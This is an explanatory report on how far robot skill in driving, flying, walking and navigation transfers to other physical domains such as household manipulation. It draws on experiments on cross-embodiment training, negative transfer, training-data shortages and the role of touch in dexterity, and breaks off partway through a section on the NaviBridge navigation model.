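# How well a robot's competence in one physical domain predicts competence in another

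## What would it mean for one physical skill to predict another?

An embodied domain is a family of physical tasks for a machine that senses and acts, such as driving, flying, walking over rough ground or housework. Robots have advanced at different speeds in these domains. Driverless cars now carry passengers commercially. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a monthly record, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). The service had by then reached 14 US cities, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026), and Waymo (2026) reports 270 million autonomous miles. Robots that pick up, wash and put away household objects are mostly still in laboratories and pilot projects.

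People who use progress in self-driving cars to predict when a robot will clean a kitchen it has never seen may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Learned transfer, the most literal sense, holds if data from driving, or the weights of a model trained on driving, make a kitchen robot perform better. Method transfer is looser. Engineers reuse techniques, tools, hardware or staff from one domain in the other, but no data or weights pass between them. For example, a team that built a traffic simulator might then build a kitchen simulator faster than it otherwise could have. Predictive value is how much success in driving should change a forecaster's probability or expected date for success in kitchens, whatever the cause.

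Learned transfer can be real but matter little to a forecast. Suppose training on driving data lets developers teach a kitchen robot with fifty fewer demonstrations, but they can't sell the robot because it breaks a glass every other day. The transfer would be measurable in an experiment but would hardly change the launch date.

Competence in one domain can also predict competence in another without any transfer between them, because both can depend on the same outside cause. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces progress in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributes at least half of the improvement in each to computing power, together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it. The computing power applied in these fields has grown by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990. Someone who saw chess programs improving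 quickly in 1995 could have correctly guessed that weather forecasts would improve too, even though playing chess teaches nothing about forecasting weather.

Self-driving cars and kitchen robots could improve together even if neither contributed to the other's progress. Suppose two companies, one making cars and the other making robots, share no data or staff. Both buy cheaper chips each year and download the same improved vision model, so the car gets better at detecting cyclists while the robot gets better at detecting spoons. A forecaster who already follows chip prices and vision models would learn less about the robot from the car's success than one who doesn't. The link also lasts only while both machines are limited by something they share. If the robot can detect every spoon but still drops them, a better vision model will help only the car.

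### How a robot acquires a skill

Testing for learned transfer means looking at how robots learn. The central object is the policy, the learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, treats it as a conditional probability distribution:

p(next *k* actions | current observation, instruction)

The observation includes camera images and the robot's readings of its own joints, and the instruction in words is optional. The robot executes some of the predicted actions, then senses and predicts again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, stress that this is a closed loop, since each action changes the world and what the robot observes next. Their example is a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. If the gripper closes and misses the cup, we can't tell from the miss alone whether the robot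 had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chose a poor grasp or moved too late.

Developers train policies in two main ways. In the first, a person demonstrates the task, usually by controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation) while software records what the robot senses and does. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes the simplest way to use these recordings, behavioural cloning, in which supervised learning trains a policy to output the person's action for each recorded situation. This method can produce intricate behaviour from hundreds to thousands of demonstrations, but a policy trained this way on a single task often fails when the objects or surroundings differ from those in the recordings.

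A robot can also learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The robot attempts the task, a reward signal scores the attempt, and training shifts the policy towards actions that earn more reward. Many systems also train a critic, a function that estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given situation. Even if the policy is frozen, a critic can help by ranking several actions the policy proposes, so that the robot executes the highest-ranked one. Developers often train on demonstrations first and use trial and error afterwards. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started with a policy that already succeeded some of the time and trained it by trial and error on many tasks at once. The policy also improved on tasks outside the practice set. This improvement was larger when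 the practice tasks were more numerous and varied, and when training used a critic rather than simple imitation of the policy's own successes.

All of this happens in a particular embodiment, a robot body with its own sensors, joints and controls. The same joint command puts the hand in a different place on an arm with longer links. Such differences are a large part of why data from one robot may be useless, or even harmful, on another.

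Current policies usually start from a model that has already been trained. A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images and text and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends a VLM to output robot or vehicle actions. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) built a VLA by adding a module to an existing VLM. The module converts the VLM's internal summary of the images and the instruction into a short sequence of arm movements. "Robot foundation model" is a broader term for a model trained on wide-ranging data that developers then use or adapt for many robot tasks.

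Co-training means training one model on data from two or more sources at once. Lin and colleagues had 523 hours of demonstrations from their own two-armed setup and tried adding other sources, including 1,150 hours from 12 other robot setups. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on data for a particular task or body. A zero-shot test uses a task, place or body for which the model had no training data. *SPACE* (2026) uses both co-training and zero-shot testing. For three tasks, the policy was co-trained on 250 demonstrations from one make of arm, the UR5, and 20 from another, the FR3. For a cloth task, it was trained on UR5 data alone and run on the FR3, so the test was zero-shot with respect to the arm.

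"With respect to" matters there because a VLA may be zero-shot in a certain kitchen and still be built on a VLM that has processed a vast number of photographs of kitchens. Such a model will probably recognise a cup, but, as Gao and colleagues point out, recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it.

### Measuring learned transfer

Call the source domain A, say driving, and the target domain B, say kitchen work. The basic measure is a subtraction:

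transfer from A to B = performance on B after training on A and B − performance on B after training on B alone

Both runs must use the same amount of B data. They must also use the same learning algorithm, a condition that Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, build into their formal definition. If the combined run used a better algorithm than the B-only run, the difference between them would mix the effect of the data with the effect of the algorithm. (Wang and colleagues subtract expected errors where the formula above subtracts performance, so in their version a positive number means harm.)

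Suppose a company trains a robot on driving video plus 200 kitchen demonstrations, and the robot completes 70% of its kitchen tasks. To tell whether the driving video helped, the company would also need to train a second, identical robot on the 200 demonstrations alone (the B-only run). If the second robot completes 50% of the tasks, the driving video added 20 percentage points. If it completes 70%, the video added nothing, and if it completes 80%, the video lowered performance by 10 points.

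Large mixed datasets make this worse. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, observe that pooling many robots' data often brings solid gains but leaves it unclear whether the model reuses motions, reuses higher-level behaviour, or only copes better with visual variety. To find out what produced the gains, researchers need an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and measures the change. Yang and colleagues also report the result of collecting the same amount of extra data on the target robot itself, which is a harder standard to meet than improving on no extra data. For example, driving data might help a kitchen robot, but much less than another week of kitchen demonstrations would.

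*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) LBM Team, reports a careful B-only comparison. The team trained models on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, fine-tuned them on individual tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on the same task data. The people running the real-world trials did not know which policy they were testing, and the order was random. Overall, the fine-tuned models did better. On one real-world task, setting a breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the task's demonstrations beat the from-scratch policy trained on all of them.

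That last result expresses transfer as data saved, which is often more useful to a forecaster than a difference in success rates because demonstrations take time and money. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (Jaquier, Welle and colleagues, 2023) lists other measures of transfer, including the head start at the beginning of training, the time needed to reach a set level of performance, and the final performance. These measures can give different results, since earlier training may help a robot learn faster without improving its final performance.

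The gain can also be negative. In the TRI trials, the fine-tuned model did worse than the from-scratch policy on a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, succeeding in about a third of attempts. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. Machine learning researchers have recognised this problem, called negative transfer, for years. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviews about fifty methods for overcoming it.

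In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) found large effects in both directions within one experiment. They trained walking policies for 16 simulated robots, first separately and then jointly. With expert recordings, joint training barely changed the average reward (63.30 separately, 63.35 jointly). They then used recordings that were 70% from the early, clumsy phase of training.

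| Simulated robot | Reward, trained alone | Reward, trained jointly | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 13.76 | 52.39 | +38.63 |
| Unitree Go1 (four legs) | 14.46 | 40.05 | +25.59 |
| ANYmal B (four legs) | 48.00 | 47.81 | −0.19 |
| Unitree H1 (two legs) | 54.47 | 6.00 | −48.47 |
| Unitree G1 (two legs) | 78.93 | 0.86 | −78.07 |
| Mean of all 16 | 39.42 | 37.57 | −1.85 |

Joint training greatly helped some four-legged robots and left two humanoids almost unable to walk, though the bottom row alone shows little effect. Abe and colleagues attribute the damage to conflicting gradients. During training, each robot's data push the shared weights in some direction, and when two robots' data push in opposing directions, the updates partly cancel. Nine of the 16 robots had four legs, so few robots were similar enough to the humanoids for their data to push the weights in the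 same direction.

Whether transfer is positive or negative also depends on the amount of B data. With no B data, the B-only policy is close to useless, so almost any success counts as positive transfer. The baseline is strong when B data is plentiful, and Wang and colleagues note that even a slightly different source can then reduce performance. A dramatic zero-shot result therefore does not imply that the same source data would help a developer who already has thousands of hours of data from the target domain.

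### How far apart two skills are

"Transfer works" means little until someone says how far the skill had to travel. Jaquier and colleagues sort cases by what changes between source and target, which can be the environment, the robot, the task, or several of these together. Their scheme suggests a rough scale for comparing experiments:

1. New place. The body and the task stay the same and the surroundings are unfamiliar, as when a robotaxi enters another city or a dishwashing robot enters a stranger's kitchen.
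2. New body of the same kind. One robot arm replaces another, or one car model replaces another.
3. New kind of body. A policy or its data move from a four-legged robot to a two-legged one, or from a wheeled robot to a drone.
4. New kind of task. The machine goes from navigation, moving itself to a place without collision, to manipulation, which means grasping, moving and changing objects.

The scale ranks the gaps but doesn't measure their size. Jaquier and colleagues sketch a formula that would combine the robot, environment and task gaps in a weighted sum, but they consider how to measure the robot and task gaps an open problem. The ranking also has exceptions. Moving a robot to a kitchen in orbit changes only the environment, but it would probably hurt the robot's performance more than a slightly longer arm would. A new task can also be similar to the old one. For example, tossing a box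 and flinging a cloth both require fast, sweeping arm movements.

Transfer also depends on what has to carry over. Yang and colleagues found that adding varied camera positions and scenes to the training data steadily raised success on the target robot, by 17% on average. Adding varied grippers raised it only from 42% to 44%, unless the dataset also contained matched demonstrations of different robots doing the same task. Varied data can teach a model to ignore a change of viewpoint, but a different gripper needs different movements. Jaquier and colleagues similarly suggest that detailed models of a body's motion transfer poorly, while more general knowledge transfers better. They cite work on quadrotor drones in which a motion model learned on one drone made a physically different drone fly worse than a controller without such a model did. On this view, driving data might help a kitchen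 robot recognise objects or anticipate people, but not judge how hard to grip a wet glass.

Experiments on similar domains cannot establish how well competence transfers between very different ones. Korniak and colleagues' robots improved on tasks they had not practised, but the researchers say that practice and test tasks must be related and that generalisation to arbitrary tasks is unrealistic in practice. Waymo's expansion to Denver changed where its cars drove, whereas going from a Waymo car to a robot washing dishes in an unfamiliar kitchen changes the place, the kind of body and the kind of task together. The new task also consists largely of touching things, which a car is built to avoid.

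## How does driving differ from handling objects in a home?

A car's software controls two main things, direction and speed. A robot arm typically has six or seven joints, so a household robot with two arms and a simple gripper on each has to coordinate 14 to 16 motions. Jointed fingers add many more. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), the roboticist Benjie Holson recalled working in 2008 on a robot hand with 22 independent motions. It was so hard to control that Holson did most remote-controlled tasks with the robot's other hand, a big two-fingered gripper.

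Contact matters even more than the number of joints. A car normally touches only the road, and on dry tarmac engineers can predict quite accurately where a given turn of the steering wheel will take it. The effect of a gripper's movement depends on the object it holds. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, points out that materials bend slightly under a grip and that friction changes with microscopic variations in a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

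Driving tolerates much larger position errors than handling objects in a home does. A US freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide and most cars are around 2 metres wide, so a car in the middle can drift by half a metre and still be in its lane. Holson guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to between 1 and 3 centimetres. That is far more accurate than staying in a lane requires and good enough for folding a towel, but too coarse for putting a key in a lock.

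Roads are also much more alike than homes. They have painted lanes, standard signs and laws about who goes first, and a taxi company can map a city before it opens there. Homes have no such laws, and their contents keep changing. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, note that nobody would want to retrain a robot after buying new pans or moving the furniture. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, scornfully compares the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations to film sets, with wide walkways and nobody around (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026).

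Success is also easier to define for a car. A drive succeeds if the passenger arrives, nobody is hurt and the car breaks no traffic laws. Whether a kitchen is clean is partly a matter of taste. Holson's rules for a set of household robot challenges had to specify that a window must have no ugly streaks and that a T-shirt must end up "tolerably folded". Generalist, a company that trains robot models, likewise says that the user ultimately defines success in robotics. This subjectivity affects training, because someone has to decide what to reward when a robot learns by trial and error.

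### Where driving is the harder problem

Much of driving consists of predicting people and negotiating with them, often with only a second or two to react. A cyclist may swerve, and the cyclist's movements depend partly on what the car does. In a home, a dirty plate stays where it is until someone moves it. Homes also contain children and pets, but a slow robot arm can usually stop when one comes near.

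Stopping is less safe for a car at speed than for a household robot. At 110 km/h a car covers about 30 metres a second, so it travels about 15 metres during a half-second delay, and halting in a fast lane creates a new danger. A household robot can work slowly. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, and argue that a robot working while its owner is out could be five times slower without losing its value.

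The hardest requirement in driving is that serious errors must be extremely rare. The US has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, Waymo's 270 million autonomous miles would include only about three deaths, so it takes an enormous amount of driving to measure whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. Brooks reports that Waymo pulled its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, though it had been carrying paying passengers for years.

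### Moravec's paradox

The usual explanation for why machines that can play chess struggle with housework comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old child. His reason, quoted in You On AI's *Moravec's Paradox*, was that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain are the product of about a billion years of evolution. Seeing and moving feel effortless to people because the machinery for them is so old and elaborate, which also makes it hard to copy.

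Moravec's paradox separates physical skills from intellectual ones but doesn't rank the physical ones, so it doesn't explain why kitchens are harder than roads, although people often cite it for that. Moravec wrote about perception and mobility, which a robotaxi needs as much as a kitchen robot does. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), an essay from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, still listed transport alongside cleaning and repair among the jobs that computing would leave to people, though cars have since learned to drive.

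*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, treats the paradox as a problem of missing data. People can't put into words how they scrub a greasy pan, so programmers can't write it down and web text doesn't contain it, but a machine could learn the skill from enough recordings of the scrubbing itself. On this view, the order in which machines master physical skills depends partly on which skills people happen to have recorded. That favors driving, which people have recorded much more than household tasks.

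### The data gap

A modern car with cameras can record what its driver saw, how far the driver turned the wheel and how hard the driver pressed the pedals. Self-driving software has to produce the same steering and pedal movements on the same kind of machine, and the carmaker doesn't have to pay the driver. A person washing dishes leaves no such record. A video would show the movements of a human hand, which the robot doesn't have, and wouldn't show how hard the hand pressed. Teleoperation records the robot's own movements, but someone has to be paid to operate a robot for every hour of data.

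Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage in robot training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data reported by August 2025 contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had together produced in under a year. At one year of data per year, it would take 100,000 years to collect as much robot data.

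The last step holds only if the rate of data collection never rises. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years' worth of data in 17 years. If it grew tenfold every year, it would take five. Goldberg doesn't expect the rate to stay fixed, and the editorial is mainly about how to raise it.

Collection has since become much faster, mostly because companies now record people instead of robots. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, she sells herself to the robots"), describes garment workers in China who earn an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing head-mounted cameras at their sewing machines. The retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of video within two years, from up to 600,000 people. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that NVIDIA has a million hours of people's activities, recorded with head and hand tracking,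 and has released a tenth of it. The table converts these figures into Goldberg's unit, counting 24 hours to a day.

| Collection | What it records | Hours | Years | Times smaller than 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated set in Goldberg's calculation | Robots under remote control | about 9,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Ambi Robotics, over four years | Robots sorting packages | about 190,000 | 22 | 4,500 |
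| Generalist, for its GEN-1 model | People wearing recording devices | over 500,000 | 57 | 1,800 |
| NVIDIA | People, with head and hand tracking | 1,000,000 | 114 | 900 |
| JD.com's plan | People, on video | 10,000,000 | 1,140 | 90 |

Cost is unlikely to stop this growth. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an industry expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, JD.com's 10 million hours would cost 6 to 8 billion yuan, which a large company could afford.

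It is less clear whether an hour of human video is as useful as an hour of robot data. As O'Shei notes, the video lacks joint torques and touch. Goldberg also doubted that anyone would soon extract precise finger movements from ordinary internet video. Devices that track the hand during recording partly solve that problem, but they don't supply the missing force data. Generalist's results are encouraging. It first trained GEN-1 without robot data, then added about an hour of robot data for each task, and reached an average of 99% on jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones. An earlier version of the model without that initial training averaged 19%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the initial training, since GEN-1 also practised by trial and error and had other improvements, but it shows that a robot can become reliable at a repetitive task without years of teleoperation.

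Simulation could supply unlimited data if it were accurate enough. Goldberg accepts that it works well for robots that fly or walk, but says it does not for manipulation, because a tiny error in the simulated friction produces a movement that looks right and fails on a real object. The company SkildAI nonetheless trains its models on simulation at massive scale. Rivière and Denain describe its robot doing the delicate job of putting earphones into their charging case the right way round. Magnets in the case probably help, however, and SkildAI did not show the robot doing the same with other objects.

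Goldberg prefers to collect data by putting robots to work on narrow jobs and recording them. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered its 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages for customers, and Waymo's taxis collect data while carrying paying passengers. The data improve the robots, which can then take on related jobs. Household robots have barely begun this cycle. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence reported that its model had run a laundry robot at a cleaning business autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). Packages and laundry are also a small part of what happens in a home, so even a large set of these recordings may contain little variety.

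It is also unclear whether robots need 100,000 years of data. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the company's robot dataset was only 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text together. Levine said nobody knows how much data is enough, and that it is more useful to ask how much a robot needs before it can do paid work and collect the rest itself. Goldberg's figure is good evidence that manipulation started with far less data than language, but it is of little use for predicting when household robots will arrive.

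### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks argued that video is the wrong kind of data, so more of it would not help. He was criticizing companies such as Tesla and Figure, which were training humanoids on recordings of people's hands.

Brooks starts from the great successes of machine learning in speech, images and text. In each, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems, for example, split sound into short frames and frequency bands before any learning begins, using methods that telephone engineers developed to compress voices while keeping them intelligible. People have recorded, stored and transmitted sound and pictures for generations, but have never had comparable technology for touch.

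Human dexterity depends heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that a robot trained only on video of moving hands lacks the touch information those movements depend on, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

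The match experiment also supports a weaker conclusion. Without touch at her fingertips, the woman was slow and clumsy, but she eventually lit the match using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand.

Brooks also pointed to Holson's challenges as examples of what any eight-year-old can do and robots with human-like hands cannot. The challenges were 15 household tasks in five events, each with a bronze, silver and gold level. Three months later, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a vision-language-action model (VLA), based on its existing model π0.6, to try them.

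| Event | Hardest task the robot completed | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: open a self-closing door with a lever handle and go through | |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | Hang a dress shirt (the gripper was too wide for the sleeve) |
| Tools | Gold: turn a key in a lock | Take the keys from a person's hand (it picked the key up from a table) |
| Fingertips | Silver: use a dog-waste bag | Peel an orange without a tool |
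| Wet work | Gold: wash a greasy pan | |

Most tasks took under nine hours of new training data, and the sock took about eight. On average, the robots completed a task in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through. Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary VLM with no earlier robot training, which completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average. The robots therefore needed their earlier training on other manipulation tasks. This is strong evidence that learning transfers within manipulation, but it doesn't show whether learning transfers from driving.

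In Scientific American's 2026 interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had expected the tasks involving a key and a peanut butter sandwich to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots had none. Their wrist cameras were close enough to show rubber fingertips deforming and a knife pressing into the bread, so the policy could infer the force from the images. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months, by Scientific American's count, and Holson admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

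This shows that robots can do these particular tasks without a sense of touch, but much of Brooks's argument survives. Physical Intelligence did not run the same tasks with touch sensors added, so nobody knows how much touch would have reduced the 48% failure rate. It also did not show the robots coping with unfamiliar objects or rooms. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. He estimated that each step towards generality takes about ten times more data, so one step would turn nine hours of recordings into ninety. Rivière and Denain add that the robot with the key was about five times slower than a person and had not been shown opening other locks.

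Some of the failures had nothing to do with learning or touch. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange with its hands and no tools. The obstacle had therefore been Physical Intelligence's gripper. Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15. Brooks has changed his forecast less, and in mid-2026 he still didn't expect dexterous robot hands to be generally available before 2030.

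### What a second attempt is worth

A robot that turns a sock inside out on half its attempts can try again after a failure, whereas a taxi that completed 52% of its trips would be useless. Being able to retry matters because household jobs involve many small actions in sequence. Suppose that washing up takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, with failures independent of each other. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 90% per step, the chance falls to about 12%.

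A robot that notices a failed step can try it again. With 99% reliability, two attempts both fail only once in 10,000 steps, and the whole job succeeds 99.8% of the time. A second attempt raises the 90% robot's success rate on the whole job from 12% to 82%, and a third raises it to 98%. Generalist reports this kind of recovery in GEN-1. When someone knocked a washer out of position in the robot's grip, the robot would put it down and pick it up again, or shift it with its other hand.

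Retrying works only if the next attempt could succeed where the last one failed, and a gripper too wide for a sleeve will fail every time. Failed attempts must also do no lasting harm. If one failure in ten breaks something, the 99% robot finishes about 98% of its jobs even with unlimited retries, and breaks something about once every 50 loads of washing-up. Many households would find that annoying but tolerable if the robot isn't handling anything precious.

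A car that misses a turning can go round the block and try again, but it can't undo a collision. If it had a 99% chance of crossing each junction safely, 18% of trips with 20 junctions would end in a crash. To crash on only one in 10,000 such trips, it could fail at no more than about five junctions in a million. At the rate Waymo was carrying passengers in California in September 2026, that would still mean about 150 crashes a month. The closest thing a robotaxi has to a second attempt is stopping to request help. Brooks describes remote staff who can tell a Waymo car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. This works only if the car detects that it needs help while it still has somewhere safe to wait.

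Levine and Holson draw different lessons from this for household robots. Patel asked Levine why these robots wouldn't repeat the history of self-driving cars, in which impressive demonstrations were followed by more than a decade of waiting. Levine answered that perception is far better than it was in 2009, and that a robot can start with a small job, make mistakes, correct them and learn from the corrections. Parents let a child wash dishes unsupervised, but not learn to drive alone. Holson still expects a long wait, and points out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Levine's view is more plausible for handling socks and plastic bowls, and Holson's for any job in which the first mistake can injure someone, such as carrying a pan of boiling water past a child or helping an elderly person out of bed.

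## Does skill transfer between cars, wheeled robots, walking robots and drones?

Cars, delivery robots, robot dogs and drones all have to reach a place without hitting anything. If data from one kind of machine can help another, it should be easiest to show among these. Researchers have tested this across increasingly different conditions and machines, starting with the same car in a new city.

### A new city

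Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained driving models only on recordings from Boston and tested them, without further training, on recordings from Singapore, where people drive on the left. Each model used camera images to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. A standard model's predicted path was, on average, 0.60 metres from the human driver's path in Boston and 5.86 metres from it in Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.32% to 6.19%.

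When the same model was trained in Singapore, its error rose only from 0.87 metres there to 1.11 metres in Boston. Naeinian and colleagues say the move from Boston to Singapore is harder because traffic switches from the right to the left, but the move from Singapore to Boston requires the opposite switch, so that can't be the whole explanation. They also trained each model only once, and another of their models lost more accuracy going to Boston than going to Singapore. The evidence is therefore stronger for a drop in an unfamiliar city than for a difference between the two directions.

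The standard model's vision component had learned from labelled everyday photographs. The researchers replaced it with components that had learned from unlabelled driving images, and the best of these cut the error in Singapore to 0.95 metres, only 1.2 times its error in Boston. But ten of the 12 versions trained on such images were still off by at least 3.5 metres in Singapore. When the best version's driving examples came from Singapore instead, its error was 2.50 metres even in that city. The unlabelled images also came from a dataset that covers both cities, so the version trained to drive in Boston had probably already processed pictures of Singapore's streets, though no examples of how to drive on them. Training the standard model on driving from both cities worked at least as well, with an average error of 0.69 metres across the two.

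A developer with no local driving data could use a map instead. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, started with a policy that imitated drivers in Boston. In simulated Singapore traffic, it reached its goal in 42% of nine-second scenarios. The researchers then built a simulator from Singapore's lane maps, speed limits and traffic density, without recordings of local drivers, and filled it with copies of the policy that practised by trial and error. The training rewarded each copy for reaching its goal and penalised it for colliding, leaving the road or straying too far from the driving it had learned in Boston. Success rose to over 90%. The simulator gave the policy the positions of nearby cars and lanes, so the experiment tested deciding where to drive, not recognising an unfamiliar street through a camera.

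Even the smallest step can therefore cause a large loss, but local information that is fairly cheap to get can repair most of it.

### New cameras and new vehicles

A cyclist ten metres ahead appears in a different part of the image if the camera sits higher or has a wider lens. A model that learned to judge distance with one set of cameras may therefore misjudge it with another. Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs*, fine-tuned a small VLM to drive using data from Waymo's camera arrangement, then tested it on recordings from cars with other arrangements.

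They tried two remedies. The first was to train the model to draw an overhead map of nearby vehicles as well, with another program supplying the answers. The part that draws the map can be removed after training. On 1,000 clips from an NVIDIA dataset, this cut the average position error by 10.1%. The second remedy was to add data from cars with different cameras. The table gives results on a second unfamiliar dataset of unusual driving situations, in which a model scores higher if its path matches ones that people rated highly.

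| Training data | Score without the map exercise | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| One camera arrangement | 3.90 | 4.64 |
| Three driving datasets | 5.13 | 4.84 |

Training on more kinds of car helped the model more than the exercise did, and once the model had that variety, the exercise lowered its score. Azevedo and colleagues conclude that techniques that look good on a single dataset may lose their value when developers train on more kinds of car, and that researchers should test for this.

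However, adding a second driving dataset slightly worsened the model's predictions on Waymo's own cameras. Its average error at the end of the predicted path rose from 5.95 to 6.02 metres, then fell to 5.85 when the researchers also added questions and answers about driving scenes. They suspect that training only on driving had weakened the model's general ability to interpret images and language, and that the questions and answers partly restored it.

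Changing the vehicle has a similar effect. *MVAdapt* (2026) presents a driving model that receives a description of the vehicle's physics along with the usual inputs. In a simulator, it completed on average over 97% of its routes in vehicles that were absent from its training data. It did worse with an extreme truck, for which a few examples of driving that truck became important.

### From a car to a drone

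Going from a car to a drone is a much bigger step than going from one car to another. In *DroNet*, Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network on images from a car, each paired with the driver's steering angle, and on 32,000 images from a bicycle, each labelled by whether a collision was close. The drone turned according to the predicted steering angle and slowed down as the predicted chance of a collision rose. Although the network was trained without any flight data, it guided a real drone through city streets, and even through indoor corridors and car parks.

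This is direct evidence that driving data can help another kind of machine, but the researchers had made flying very similar to driving. The drone moved in a horizontal plane, and the network chose only its direction and forward speed. The drone's own software kept it in the air.

Combining data from many robots requires a common format for their actions, because a command that turns one robot's wheels may not work on another. Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *GNM*, collected 60 hours of recordings from six robots, the fastest of which could travel about 20 times as fast as the slowest. Their policy produced waypoints, which are positions the robot should reach in the next few moments, and they divided each waypoint by the robot's top speed. In places with tight passages or sharp turns, a wheeled robot that was not in the training data got 26% of the way to its goal on average with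 ordinary waypoints, and 95% with scaled ones. The policy also steered a small drone, which the researchers kept one metre above the ground.

The training sets then grew quickly. Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) trained *ViNT* on over 100 hours of data from eight kinds of robot, and could adapt it to a new robot or place with as little as one hour of data. A later model, OmniVLA, was trained on about 10,000 hours, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

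Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model*, trained a model on eight million samples from four-legged robots, drones, wheeled robots and cars. It scored 84.3 on a driving benchmark, against 88.1 for the best driving-only model in their comparison. Adding the other tasks' data raised success at following a particular person from 12.6% to 62.0%. However, the model trained on following alone had learned mostly with one camera and was tested with four. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the other tasks' recordings from several cameras, so it may be weak evidence that learning to drive helps a robot follow someone.

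### NaviBridge

Kong, Guo and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *What Transfers in Navigation?* They trained one model, NaviBridge, for indoor ground robots, outdoor ground robots, drones and cars, and a specialist for each. All the models began as the same video-prediction model. Each received five recent camera images and a goal (a position, an instruction in words or a command such as "turn left"), then predicted the next five waypoints and the images the camera would record on the way.

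Like GNM, NaviBridge uses scaled waypoints. Each action is the step from one waypoint to the next, divided by a typical distance for that source of data:

scaled step = (next position − previous position) ÷ scale

The model learns movements as multiples of a scale, which is 0.30 metres for indoor robots, 0.60 for outdoor robots, about 2.70 for drones and 3.50 for cars. An indoor robot moving 0.30 metres forward and a car moving 3.50 metres forward therefore both count as a step of 1 straight ahead. When the model runs, its software multiplies each step by the machine's scale to get a distance in metres. A separate controller then works out how to move the legs, wheels or propellers.

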